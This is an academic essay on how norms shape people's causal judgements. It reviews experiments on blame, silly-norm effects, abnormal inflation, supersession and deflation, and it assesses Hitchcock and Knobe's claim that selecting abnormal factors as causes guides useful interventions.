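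Participants still blamed Zoe for logging in, however, rating it −2.00 on average on a scale from −3 (very blameworthy) to +3 (very praiseworthy). Reuter and colleagues point out that on Alicke's model this disapproval could be enough to make participants exaggerate her causal role in what followed. They add that participants may have assumed the rule-breaker had done something rare, in which case a statistical norm would explain their causal judgements. The pen story avoids that problem because everyone in it takes pens.

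Praise for an action does not seem to be enough on its own to make people see it as a cause. In the blame ratings, participants gave Alice an average of +1.43 for following the company's rule, but hardly any named her as the cause of the email. This also weakens a possible reply about the drug story, that people admired the doctor's gamble and exaggerated his part in the recovery so that they could praise him.

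The bad outcome produced the most surprising result. When both women logged in together without breaking any rule and the computer deleted customer emails, the share of participants who said both had caused it fell from 81.5% to 48.6%. The share who said neither had caused it rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. A good outcome made no difference.

People became more reluctant to name a cause when the outcome was bad, whereas Alicke's model predicts that they would be readier to name one because they would be keener to find someone to blame. Their ratings of the two women's actions stayed close to zero whether the outcome was bad or neutral. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people connect causing an outcome with being responsible for it, and that they don't hold anyone responsible for a bad outcome that nobody foresaw or intended. They did not measure responsibility, so this remains a guess. Driver's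 idea would also fit, since people may hear "Who caused some work emails to be deleted?" as a search for a culprit and answer "neither" to avoid naming one.

Reuter and colleagues also count this result against Hitchcock and Knobe, whose account leaves no room for moral judgements about the outcome. The objection is fair if the account is meant to cover every moral influence on causal judgement. But the argument that a selective concept of cause is useful requires only that violating a norm makes a factor more likely to count as a cause, and this can be true even if there are other influences.

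### Green caps and sailors' knots

The bias view and the responsibility view are hard to separate, because both predict that people will see wrongdoers as causes. They differ over whether this is a mistake. To test them, researchers need a feature of a person that should not affect his responsibility for an outcome. If it still affects judgements about whether he caused the outcome, that favours the bias view.

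Alicke tested this in 1992 with a story about a driver who speeds home and has a collision. In one version he wants to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other a vial of cocaine. People judged the driver with the cocaine to be more of a cause of the collision. Sytsma later repeated the study and found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was a worse driver. Driving ability bears on responsibility for a crash, so the responsibility view could explain the result.

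Güver and Kneer used rules instead of motives, in five experiments with 2,688 participants. In their first story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither of them knows that the powder can burn. It reaches Mark's cigarette and catches fire, and several people are injured. There were four versions:

- No norm: nothing is said about whether people may smoke.
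- Pertinent norm: the festival forbids smoking.
- Non-pertinent norm: the festival forbids people to go topless, and Mark is wearing only his underwear.
- Silly norm: the festival has asked everyone to wear a green cap, to break a world record, and Mark decides not to.

Each participant read one version and rated, among other things, how far they agreed that Mark caused the injuries. Participants rated Mark as more of a cause, and blamed him more, when he broke any of the three rules, even though everyone in the debate would accept that a smoking ban matters here and a missing cap does not. They did not think he knew the injuries would occur or wanted them to, so they were not inferring from the missing cap that he meant harm.

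Another 287 people read the version without a rule and one of the others on the same page, and rated both men, who had different names. Güver and Kneer expected the comparison to make people reflect on whether the rule mattered. They then repeated both experiments with a story in which Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his building, sparks from construction work set them alight, and the fire injures several tenants. The pertinent rule forbade storing things near entrances, the non-pertinent rule required blue bags instead of grey ones, and the silly rule required tying the bags with a special sailor's knot.

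The table gives the size of the norm effect on causal ratings as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Rule broken | Festival, one version each | Festival, side by side | Rubbish bags, one version each | Rubbish bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
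| Pertinent | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Non-pertinent | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

When people saw only one version, even a silly rule involving a sailor's knot had a large effect. When they saw two versions, the effect of the silly rules almost disappeared, and more than three-quarters of participants gave both men the same causal rating. Güver and Kneer conclude that people themselves do not think such rules should count, and that the effect is therefore a bias.

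A supporter of the responsibility view could reply that someone who ignores rules seems careless, and that careless people ought to foresee accidents. Güver and Kneer tested this in two more experiments, one with the rubbish bags and one with a story about a shooting range. Some participants rated how foreseeable an injury was before learning that anyone had been hurt, and others rated it afterwards. Those who already knew about the injury thought it more foreseeable when Mark had broken a non-pertinent or silly rule. Those who did not know saw no significant difference (*d* no higher than 0.14). When they later learned of the injury, they still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause (*d* between 0.57 and 0.81). The rule-breaker seemed careless only in hindsight, so apparent carelessness can't justify the causal ratings.

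Blame ratings, by contrast, accounted for nearly all of the rules' effect on causal ratings. Güver and Kneer combined the data from people who had seen only one version of the festival or rubbish story. Once they allowed for how much each person blamed Mark, none of the three kinds of rule had a significant remaining effect. The bias view predicts this result, but the result does not show which judgement came first. People who think that Mark caused the injuries have a reason to blame him for them, which would produce the same correlation.

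The side-by-side comparison also needs some caution, because people who read two nearly identical stories on one page may work out what the researchers are interested in and try to be consistent about it. Reflection also weakens tendencies that have nothing to do with blame. In Dixon and Byrne's betting experiments, asking people about the best decision almost removed their preference for imagining a gambler's usual bet. So an effect that fades when people think harder could come from either counterfactual relevance or blame.

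### Can the counterfactual account explain the cap?

The missing cap is a problem for Hitchcock and Knobe as well. On their account, people notice that Mark is not wearing a cap, imagine that he is, and ask whether the injuries would still have occurred. The injuries would have occurred anyway, so this abnormal feature should not have made Mark seem more of a cause.

This difficulty did not arise in the telephone experiment, because Zoe's logging in both broke the rule and helped produce the email. Mark's bare head broke a rule but had no effect on the powder. His smoking helped start the fire, but it broke no rule in the version with the cap.

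Güver and Kneer describe their evidence against the counterfactual account as preliminary, because they did not ask participants what they thought would have happened if Mark had obeyed. Hitchcock and Knobe's defenders could reply that participants rated whether Mark caused the injuries, not whether his bare head did. If the broken rule made Mark himself seem abnormal, people may have imagined a more ordinary festivalgoer in his place, perhaps one who was not smoking. The shooting-range story makes this easier, since its non-pertinent rule forbids anyone to use the range without protective gloves and glasses, and Mark could have obeyed it by not shooting at all.

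This reply keeps the mechanism but makes it less precise. If an irrelevant oddity can make everything about a person seem abnormal, people will often think of alternatives that don't show which feature of the situation made the difference. That would weaken the claim that thinking about alternatives guides people to good interventions.

Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips found that people do not judge someone who unknowingly breaks a norm to be more of a cause than someone who obeys it. Blame explains this easily, since ignorance is often an excuse. Kirfel and Phillips explain it by counterfactual relevance, proposing that people do not see the behaviour as abnormal when the agent does not know it breaks a norm. But an action can break a rule without the agent knowing, so Hitchcock and Knobe would have to say that normality depends partly on what the agent knows.

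### Which blame explanations survive

Neither plain confusion nor the reluctance to accuse that Driver proposes can explain the norm effect in general, because people also show it in cases about wires and balls. Either may still play a part when the question names a person. "Professor Smith caused the problem" sounds like an accusation, while saying that a wire caused a short circuit by touching the battery sounds like a diagnosis. If Driver is right about the pen story, people know that the assistant was a cause too and are selective only in what they say. Naming causes could then still direct attention to good targets, but its usefulness would come from a habit of conversation rather than from the concept of cause.

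Samland and Waldmann's view has a similar consequence. If "cause" has a descriptive reading and an accountability reading, and norms affect only the second, then Hitchcock and Knobe have explained why it is useful to ask who is accountable. The descriptive concept could still be as egalitarian as Lewis wanted. Güver and Kneer think their side-by-side results are a problem for this view. In the festival study, a single question covered both the man who broke the smoking ban and the man who did not, with one scale directly below the other, and about two-thirds of participants rated the two men differently. It is hard to see why participants would read "cause" one way for the first man and another way for the second.

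The bias view has its best support in cases where the rule has nothing to do with the outcome. For example, making everyone wear a green cap would not prevent fires. A bias would also do the most damage in these cases. Güver and Kneer worry that juries, which decide questions of causation in common-law countries, might exaggerate the causal role of a defendant who had broken an irrelevant rule.

Many everyday rules, though, exist to prevent the harm that follows when people break them. Someone who names the smoker as the cause only out of irritation has still named a person whose behaviour it would help to change. How far blame undermines the claim of usefulness therefore depends on how often people disapprove of someone for an irrelevant reason. It is also unclear whether the bias view covers the pertinent rules, because their effect stayed between 0.70 and 0.79 when people could compare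 the two cases. Güver and Kneer suggest that the bias may just persist, like the tendency to choose differently when a doctor describes the same treatment in terms of lives saved or lives lost. But a bias that survives comparison is hard to distinguish from a considered belief that the rule matters, and they leave the question open.

The responsibility view survives if its supporters allow that breaking a relevant rule can make someone responsible even for harm he could not have foreseen. It threatens the claim that a selective concept of cause is useful less than the other rival views do, because Hitchcock and Knobe themselves regard blaming as one way of trying to change how a person behaves. A concept that picked out responsible people would often pick out people whose behaviour needs to change, but it would not obviously pick out objects such as the wire in the short circuit example.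 Supporters could reply that an object can be "responsible" in a non-moral sense, and participants in the ball experiment did hold the paddle more responsible when it unexpectedly stayed still. But supporters would then be explaining the short circuit almost exactly as Hitchcock and Knobe do, by pointing out that the red wire was somewhere it was not supposed to be.

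## Why change what is abnormal?

Even if people pick out abnormal factors as causes, and not just because they blame somebody, the usefulness of this habit depends on step 4 of the argument, that making an abnormal factor more normal is generally better than leaving it in place and counteracting it. Hitchcock and Knobe defend this step differently for each kind of norm.

### The reviewer who hates "and"

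Changing what is statistically abnormal is useful because people want strategies that will work again. The writers whose reviewer hated the word "and" could have avoided the rejection by getting the paper to somebody else or by removing nearly every "and". But they will rarely meet such a reviewer again, so Hitchcock and Knobe think it would make no sense to write papers to suit him. Similarly, they argue that people imagining alternatives to plan for the future need to think about the situations they will probably face, which are seldom like the freak event that has just happened.

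But the fact that few papers go to this reviewer doesn't show that avoiding him prevents more rejections. Suppose that he gets 2 papers in every 100, every paper uses "and" freely, and no other reviewer rejects anything.

| Strategy | Rejections prevented | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find another reviewer whenever he is assigned | 2 | 2 |
| Remove "and" from every paper | 2 | 100 |
| Remove "and" only from the papers he will review | 2 | 2 |

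All three strategies prevent both rejections. Removing the "and"s does not help most papers, but neither does changing the reviewer, because most papers were never going to him.

How often somebody has to act can break the tie. Writers who don't know who will review their papers would have to edit all 100 of them, while an editor would have to replace the reviewer only twice. If both changes take an hour, that is 100 hours of work against 2. More generally, suppose an outcome needs two factors, one present in a proportion *p* of cases and the other in *q*. Removing the first takes an amount of effort *a* each time, and removing the second takes *b*. Removing either one wherever it occurs prevents the outcome every time, so removing the first takes less effort overall when *pa* < *qb*. Here *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 1, so replacing the reviewer is the better strategy unless it takes more than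 50 times as much effort as editing a paper.

This large margin can disappear if nobody knows which reviewer is the odd one, because an editor might have to question all 100 reviewers before replacing the odd one twice. At an hour for each step, this would take 102 hours, slightly longer than editing the papers. Writers also usually can't choose their reviewers.

Side effects can also break the tie. Papers with hardly any "and"s are awkward to read, and if ordinary reviewers turned down three of them for that reason, removing "and" would cause more rejections than it prevented. Insisting on reviewers with ordinary standards might also have side benefits. If another three papers in 100 went to people with different quirks, such as a hatred of semicolons, this policy would prevent all five rejections, while removing "and" would still prevent only two. This is probably the best way to understand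 the claim that the normal strategy generalises, although it depends on describing the strategy as "avoid reviewers with bizarre standards", not "avoid this man".

The answer also depends on which cases people expect to meet. In a footnote, Hitchcock and Knobe explain that one of them had a high-school philosophy teacher with this dislike of "and", and they jokingly blame him for the colons, semicolons and dashes in their article. That teacher was the normal reader for a pupil who handed in work to him every week, so avoiding "and" was a sensible policy.

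### When people want the outcome to happen again

The statistical reason works much better for good outcomes. In the drug story, a patient recovers because a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a request for the drug, and the doctor violates hospital policy by signing. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine that the administrators want more kidney patients to receive the drug. Encouraging pharmacists to sign would do little, because they probably sign such requests already and the doctors would still refuse. Encouraging the doctors to sign would almost certainly get the drug to more patients.

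Here frequency does determine which factor to change to bring about an outcome. Suppose a patient needs approval from both a pharmacist and a doctor to get a drug. Pharmacists approve 98 of every 100 requests and doctors approve 2, independently of each other, so about 2 patients in 100 get the drug. If pharmacists approved every request, the number would still be only 2, but if doctors did, it would be 98. Removing either factor is enough to prevent an outcome that needs both, but anyone who wants to bring it about has to supply the one that is usually missing, which is the abnormal one.

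But the administrators would be trying to get more doctors to do the abnormal thing, whereas step 4 recommends making an abnormal factor more normal. They should talk to the people whom selection picks out, but they should ask for the opposite of what the hospital's rule requires. The hospital made its rule because of the drug's side effects, which are no less dangerous after one lucky recovery. Before encouraging anybody, the administrators would need to decide whether the rule was a mistake.

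### The professor and the assistant

Hitchcock and Knobe's moral reason is that when people could prevent an outcome equally well by improving something bad or by spoiling something good, it is better to improve what is bad. More generally, people who want to avoid an outcome want to do so without something else going wrong, so it makes sense for them to consider possibilities in which everyone behaves as they should.

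In the pen story, stopping the assistant while letting Professor Smith carry on would make her bear the inconvenience of his misconduct, which seems unfair. Unlike the statistical reason, this one can favor changing one factor over the other even when both are equally common, as they are in this story.

Fairness can also conflict with the statistical reason. Knobe reports that people still treat the professor as more of a cause after learning that professors always take pens and assistants never do. If an assistant then took a pen on one unusual day, stopping her would take one intervention, while stopping the professors would take one every day. Stopping the professors would still be fairer, even though it requires more interventions.

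Hitchcock and Knobe expect some readers to complain that their reasons for changing what is abnormal are unrelated, and others to complain that the reasons are all the same. They reply that the reasons appeal to different kinds of norm but share a structure, because each favours replacing something abnormal with something more normal. That reply is enough when the norms agree. When the norms disagree, people who combine them into one overall sense of normality still pick out a single cause, but Hitchcock and Knobe don't show that these people have weighed frequency against fairness correctly.

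### Lauren, Jane and the oil

A misplaced wire isn't morally bad, so we need a different reason to correct violations of norms of proper functioning. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Somebody could have prevented this by making Lauren do her job or by getting Jane to do it instead.

Hitchcock and Knobe prefer the first solution because whoever set up the production line assumed that Jane would not oil machines. Sending her to do it might keep her from her own work, put too many people in the room, or cause some other problem nobody has thought of. If both women follow the rules, neither has to consult the other or understand the machine. If Lauren oils it only when she feels like it, Jane has to ask her each time or inspect the machine herself, which she may not know how to do.

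The same goes for the machine with the two wires. Moving the black wire would also prevent the short circuit, but it might not be able to carry as much current as the red one. An electrician would have to understand how the machine works to move the black wire, but would need only the original design to put the red wire back.

Knobe had already published ratings for the factory story in 2005. Thirty-five people rated each statement on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.34 for "Lauren caused the machine to break down" and 0.37 for the same statement about Jane. On average, people firmly rejected the statement about Jane but agreed only slightly with the one about Lauren.

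This reason is strongest when the person intervening knows little about the system. People who follow a design benefit from its maker's knowledge, even if they don't know why it has the parts it has. An engineer who knows that the two wires are identical has less need to rely on the design.

The comparison between Lauren and Jane also leaves out the option of giving Jane the job permanently. Using her as a substitute is difficult because nobody knows from day to day whether she is needed, and a permanent assignment would remove that uncertainty. Reminding Lauren is easiest if she forgets once, but if she forgets every week, it might be better to change the rule than to keep enforcing it. People who think only about how the factory was meant to run may not consider this.

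### Bad rules and pointless ones

Hitchcock and Knobe accept that some rules carry no moral weight. They imagine a company, owned by rich and corrupt people, that makes dolls too expensive for most families. Its rules keep production efficient, but it might not be wrong for an employee to break them, since making a few more or fewer dolls would not hurt any innocent person much. They group these rules with norms of proper functioning. Restoring normal behaviour is still a good way to get the dolls made, just as moving the red wire is a good way to get the machine running.

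The example shows that a target can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The owners would do well to make a careless employee follow the rules, but someone who thought the owners deserved to lose money would have no reason to. So when Hitchcock and Knobe describe actual causes as the factors that people should change, "should" can mean only that changing them is a good way to serve the system's purpose, not that the purpose is worth serving.

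The problem is bigger when the norm is more harmful. In *A Job for Philosophers* (2018), Robin Zheng gives the example of men's unemployment. Some people see working women as the cause and overlook globalisation and the decline of industry, because women were once expected to stay at home and some people still expect it. By the traditional norm, a woman with a job is the abnormal factor, and making the situation more normal would mean sending her home. This would be unjust even if it got some men back into work. People can use a bad norm to pick out causes in the same way as a good one, but the moral reason for changing what is abnormal applies only when the norm is good. Hitchcock and Knobe accordingly defend the rule about pens as a reasonable policy.

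None of the reasons supports selecting people who break a pointless rule. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* gives the example of a rule that lets people skate on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. If a skater in a grey shirt runs into a pedestrian, making him change his shirt wouldn't have prevented the collision. Making him leave the path would have, but the same is true of a skater in blue. Grey shirts also aren't bad, and they don't disrupt any working system. If people respond to this rule as they did to the one about green caps at a festival, they will see the skater in grey as more of a cause, and the extra attention to him will serve no purpose.

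### When people disagree about the norm

Unjust norms don't automatically determine what people call a cause. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a comment on the philosopher James Woodward, Knobe discusses a woman called Samantha, whose genes are connected with her illiteracy only because her society is racist. Even if racism is entirely usual there, someone who thinks it wrong will still tend to imagine the society without it. In that imagined society, Samantha's genes would not lead to illiteracy, so this person will be inclined to deny that they are really the cause.

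A person's values can therefore override what is usual. This is useful if the values are good, but people with different values will pick different causes. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found this in a study of attitudes to abortion. As Knobe summarises it, participants who described themselves as pro-life were more inclined than pro-choice participants to see a woman's seeking an abortion as a cause of what happened later. *Cause and Norm* uses the study as evidence that people's judgements of good and bad, and not only the rules of an office or a hospital, affect their causal judgements.

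*Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* reports a related result. Participants read about a patient whose death could be attributed to a car accident alone or to both the accident and a surgeon. Those who disapproved more of euthanasia were more likely to name both, while those who approved more of organ donation were more likely to name only the accident. The effects were small. Attitudes to euthanasia accounted for about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, and attitudes to donation for about 4%.

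These studies support the descriptive half of the argument but create a difficulty for the other half. The two sides in the abortion study focus on different things in the same events. If one intervention would in fact be best, the people who are wrong about which one it is are focusing on the wrong thing. Hitchcock and Knobe could reply that each side picks targets that suit its own aims, since someone who thinks abortion is wrong will want to prevent it. That is true, but then selection helps people act on values they already hold and doesn't help them find out whether those values are right.

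It may still help the two sides understand each other. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, represents disagreements about causes as disagreements about which states of affairs are defaults and which are deviations. People who accept the same structural equations could use this to see that they are arguing about norms, and stop looking for further facts to settle the dispute.

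### Who causes poverty?

Zheng thinks much of the argument about poverty is of this kind. Some people explain poverty by the behaviour of the poor, such as lack of effort or drug use, and others by circumstances such as low wages or discrimination. Everyone can agree that both play a part. The economist Rebecca Blank, whose review of the debate Zheng discusses, found some evidence for each of the main theories and doubted that research alone would settle the dispute. *Cause and Norm* discusses judgements about single events, while these explanations concern a general condition, but people select among the contributing factors in a similar way.

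Zheng uses the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's account of how people select causes. On this account, people treat a factor as a cause if they are willing to change it, and as a background condition if they want to keep it or don't care about it. This could explain why "Wealthy people cause drug abuse" sounds odd. More money for rehabilitation centres might reduce drug abuse, but few people expect the rich to give up their wealth to fund them.

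If Kronfeldner is right, selection is much less useful as a guide to what people should change, because they name as causes only what they are already willing to change. Selection is more useful on Hitchcock and Knobe's account, where the criterion is normality, because people can notice that something is abnormal before they decide what to do about it. But the two criteria overlap, since people are often unwilling to change an arrangement because they regard it as normal. If they think it normal for the rich to keep their money, for example, they are unlikely to imagine the alternative, so they won't notice what it would prevent.

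People's interests also appear to affect which explanations they choose. In surveys that Zheng cites, white, male and middle-class people were more likely to explain poverty by the behaviour of the poor, while black, female and working-class people were more likely to mention circumstances. These groups differ in many ways, but a natural experiment in Buenos Aires compared two groups of squatters who were otherwise essentially alike. The state gave legal title to some and not others, depending on whether the original owners of the land would accept compensation. Those who got titles became significantly more likely to believe that hard work pays off and that people can succeed without the support of a large group. The study measured general beliefs rather than explanations of anyone's poverty, but it suggests that people can come to favour explanations that give no reason to change their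 own new advantages.

Zheng's remedy is to argue openly about the norms. People who came to think that the rules of international trade were unfair would no longer find it strange to say that wealthy countries cause poverty. This is a reason to keep a selective concept of cause and improve the norms people use with it, but it also means we can't rely on the concept to expose a bad norm.

### Lightning and the cheapest precaution

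Some abnormal factors are bad targets because nobody can change them. People say that lightning caused a forest fire and don't mention the dry wood. But nobody can stop lightning, whereas a forester can clear away some of the wood, even though dry wood is normal in a forest. According to step 4, people should avoid this kind of intervention, because it leaves the abnormal factor alone and changes something normal to compensate.

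Naming the lightning as the cause can still be informative. Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, use an example about a golfer who carelessly breaks a man's nose with her club. Lightning strikes and kills him on his way to hospital. He would not have been there if she had been more careful, but under a test of "directness" that American courts use, the lightning breaks the causal chain between her swing and his death. Naming the lightning directs attention away from the golfer's carelessness, which is a poor target for intervention because making golfers more careful would prevent many broken noses but hardly any deaths by lightning. It doesn't provide a better target, though, because sheltering from a storm protects people from the lightning's effects without changing the lightning itself.

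Rules can move attention to something people can control. In another of Güver and Kneer's cases, a cat startles a woman on a footpath, she steps sideways, and a man on rollerblades runs into her. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports that participants overwhelmingly named the cat as the cause, but overwhelmingly named the skater when the story included a ban on skating there. A skater can obey a ban, but nobody can do much about a stray cat. Since rules are usually about things people can do, prescriptive norms will tend to pick out factors that somebody can change, while statistical norms can just as well pick out factors that nobody can change.

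In *The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi deals with the problem directly by proposing to treat whoever could have avoided a harm most cheaply as its cause. If the courts made that person pay, those best able to prevent accidents would have a reason to do so, and the total cost to society would be as low as possible. On this view, lightning could never be the cause, because it can't take precautions or pay damages.

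The two approaches differ on the pen case. The receptionist's repeated reminders to the professors have failed, so the easiest precaution might be for her to keep one pen in a drawer. Calabresi's proposal could then make her the cause of her own problem, though she has broken no rule and done nothing unusual. Hitchcock and Knobe only compare stopping the professor with stopping the assistant, so they don't consider this precaution. They could say that she shouldn't have to hide her own pens, and many people would agree, but a pen in the drawer would have let her write down her message.

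Although Hitchcock and Knobe distance their standard from economic cost, only the moral reason is independent of costs. The other two depend on them in a broader sense. Avoiding the odd reviewer is better than giving up "and" only because it takes less work or does less damage, and the case for reminding Lauren is that it avoids trouble elsewhere in the factory. Calabresi asks people to work out the costs, while Hitchcock and Knobe think normality is a good enough guide to them. Relying on normality may be an advantage in everyday life, since most people know what usually happens and what the rules are, but few know what each possible precaution would cost.

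### Is working in general enough?

The forest fire and the drawer don't refute Hitchcock and Knobe, who need only show that picking out the abnormal factor usually leads people to the better intervention. In many ordinary cases, as in the factory, the rule is sensible, the person who broke it can easily do better next time, and following it would have prevented the outcome. Picking out the abnormal factor in such cases saves people from considering everything else they might have changed.

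It is less clear what Hitchcock and Knobe should compare selection by normality with. It can easily be more helpful than a list of everything the outcome depended on, since such a list doesn't rank anything. But people who have the list usually also know something about what they want and about the difficulty and drawbacks of each change. They could use this knowledge to choose what to change without calling anything "the cause". Selection by normality has to do better than that, or nearly as well with less effort.

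The kind of mistake matters as well as the number, because mistakes that come from a shared norm are harder to discover than random ones. If selection went wrong at random, people would often notice that an intervention had failed and try another. But when everyone takes an unjust arrangement for granted, nobody proposes changing it, so people don't find out that changing it would have worked.

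## Which causes do people select, and can a formula predict it?

The reasons for changing what is abnormal support the concept of cause only if people do select abnormal factors. In 2009 the main evidence came from stories that all had a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome needs both of two factors. The receptionist's problem arose because two people took pens, the patient's recovery needed two signatures, and the short circuit needed two wires to touch the battery. Psychologists have since varied the structure as well as the normality of each factor, and have found that in some structures people favour the normal factor instead.

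### Committees, coins and dice

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, described a professor who gets new computers only if the IT committee and the department's budget committee both approve her application. Both approve. Some participants read that the budget committee almost always approves applications, and others that it almost never does. Those who read that approval was rare agreed substantially more that it caused the professor to get her computers. People rate a factor in a conjunctive structure as more of a cause when it is abnormal, an effect called abnormal inflation.

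Rules have the same effect. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe 2016) describes a version of the pen story in which professors are allowed to take pens, just as assistants are. Participants who read it were significantly less inclined to say that Professor Smith caused the problem. Professors usually take pens in both versions, so the difference comes from the rule.

A factor's rating also depends on how normal the other factor is. Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) told participants about Alex, who flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. In one version, he wins if the coin comes up heads and the dice total more than 2, which has a 35 in 36 chance. In the other, the dice must total more than 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. In both versions, he gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when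 he also needed the very unlikely roll, although he needed heads just as much in both versions.

This effect is called supersession. When an outcome requires two factors together (a conjunctive structure), people rate one factor as less of a cause if the other is abnormal. The effect also occurs when the abnormal factor breaks a rule. In another of Kominsky's stories, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there. Hitchcock and Knobe had inferred from the low ratings for the assistant that people treat possible causes as rivals, and these experiments tested that idea directly.

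Supersession disappeared when Alex needed either heads or a high roll, rather than both. In this disjunctive structure, where either factor is enough for the outcome, participants gave the coin about the same rating however unlikely the high roll was.

A factor's own normality also works differently in disjunctive structures. Suppose the professor needs approval from only one committee, and both approve. People rate a committee as less of a cause if it rarely approves anything. A formula predicted this effect, called abnormal deflation, before two studies in *Normality and actual causal strength* found it.

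### A formula for causal strength

The formula is based on an idea about how people imagine alternatives. Icard and Knobe propose that people consider a random sample of the ways an event could have gone. To judge whether a factor C caused an outcome, someone repeatedly imagines C happening or not happening. The more normal C is, the more often they imagine it happening. Each time, they apply one of two tests:

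- If they imagine C not happening, they keep everything else as it actually was and ask whether the outcome would have been absent. This tests whether C was necessary.
- If they imagine C happening, they let everything else vary as it normally would and ask whether the outcome would occur. This tests whether C is sufficient.

C's score is the proportion of tests it passes. If P(C) is the proportion of imagined cases in which C happens, then in the long run:

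score of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Suppose that C and another factor, A, both happened. In a conjunctive structure, the outcome requires both. It would not have occurred without C, so C's necessity is 1. C produces the outcome only if A also happens, so C's sufficiency is P(A). The score is therefore 1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C).

In a disjunctive structure, A would have produced the outcome without C, so necessity is 0. C is enough by itself, so sufficiency is 1, and the score is P(C).

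Suppose C is rare and A is common, with P(C) = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.9. In the conjunctive structure, C scores 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99, and A scores 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19.

| | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| C, the rare factor | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| A, the common factor | 0.19 | 0.9 |

The order reverses because people mostly imagine a rare factor not happening, so its score depends mainly on whether it was necessary, whereas a common factor's score depends mainly on whether it was sufficient.

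The conjunctive score can also be written as 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)). Unless A is certain, the score falls as P(C) rises, which is abnormal inflation. (Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, derives the same expression but writes that it increases as C becomes more normal. This must be a slip, because he then derives inflation from the expression.) The score rises with P(A), which is supersession. Alex's coin, with P(C) = 0.5, scores 0.99 when he needs the easy roll and 0.51 when he needs the hard one. In the disjunctive structure, the score does not depend on P(A), so there is no supersession, and it rises with P(C), which is abnormal deflation.

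P(C) measures how readily people imagine C, which may differ from how likely they think it is. Someone who sees the police deny a suspect his rights may imagine them respecting those rights, because they ought to, even if she believes they hardly ever do. A forbidden action can therefore have a low P(C) even if it is common. In effect, the formula quantifies what *Cause and Norm* called relevance. But nobody knows what number to assign to breaking a rule about pens, so in such cases the formula predicts only which rating will be higher.

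### A hundred pairs of boxes

Researchers can use games of chance to test the formula with actual numbers. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) described a casino game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking. To win a dollar, he needs green from the left box and blue from the right, and he gets both. Pictures of the boxes showed participants how likely each colour was. Each probability ranged from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving a hundred combinations.

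The 999 participants each saw up to five combinations and rated how strongly they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. Another 1,013 people did the same for a game in which either colour was enough to win. Each combination received about 50 ratings in each game.

Morris and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted straight lines to them. The table shows how the green ball's rating changed, apparently for each 0.1 rise in a probability, and the average change the formula gives.

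| | Both needed: ratings | Both needed: formula | Either enough: ratings | Either enough: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green becomes more likely | −0.02 | −0.045 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| Blue becomes more likely | +0.03 | +0.055 | −0.005 | 0 |

The ratings show inflation, supersession and deflation, all in the directions the formula predicts. They also show a small effect the formula does not predict. When either ball was enough, participants rated the green ball as slightly less of a cause if blue was more likely, mostly because of the cases where blue was certain.

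The formula does worse on the size of the effects. It predicts that deflation is more than twice as steep as inflation, but deflation was weaker in the ratings. Across the hundred combinations, its scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 when Joe needed both balls and 0.64 when he needed only one. An older measure did equally well when he needed both. It scores the green ball by how much the probability that Joe won rises when we learn that he drew it. But this measure always gives a rarer ball a higher score, so it gets the direction wrong when either ball is enough.

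When Joe needed both balls and green was certain, the green ball's average rating was 0.27, lower than the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend in the other ratings. This extra drop may be why people are so reluctant to say that oxygen caused a fire, since there is always oxygen in the air. But the rating was still well above zero, which counts against what some psychologists think, that people treat anything certain as a mere enabling condition and not as a cause at all.

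When blue was certain, the probability of green no longer affected the ratings, unless green was certain too. Morris and colleagues write that none of the models they tested captured the effects of certainty, but the formula does predict most of this effect. If P(A) = 1, C's score is 1 whatever P(C) is. The formula clearly fails when green is certain. Green's score then equals P(A), so the probability of blue should have its largest effect on the ratings, but it had no detectable effect.

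### What deflation does to the 2009 claim

Hitchcock and Knobe claimed that, among the factors an outcome depended on, people tend to select the abnormal ones. Strictly speaking, deflation is not a counterexample to this claim. If either committee's approval was enough and both approved, the outcome depended on neither approval, because the professor would still have got her computers if only one committee had approved.

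This defence has a serious drawback, however, because people do call such factors causes. In Joe's either-colour game, the green ball's average rating was 0.64 even when blue was certain. Someone who judged causes only by imagining that one event hadn't happened and checking whether the outcome changed would conclude that neither ball caused the win. The account in *Cause and Norm* therefore leaves out something people do when they judge causes.

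Hitchcock and Knobe have each since helped to develop a formal model that could fill the gap. In Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock's model (2015), people can imagine changes to other factors as well as the one they are judging. To see that the green ball made a difference, they imagine Joe drawing neither colour, and they count the green ball as a cause if that alternative is more normal than what happened. The rarer green balls are, the more normal it is for Joe to draw neither colour, so rarity can only help a green ball to count as a cause, but the ratings show the opposite. Morris and colleagues had to add assumptions to get numerical predictions from this model, but it does not predict deflation on any natural reading.

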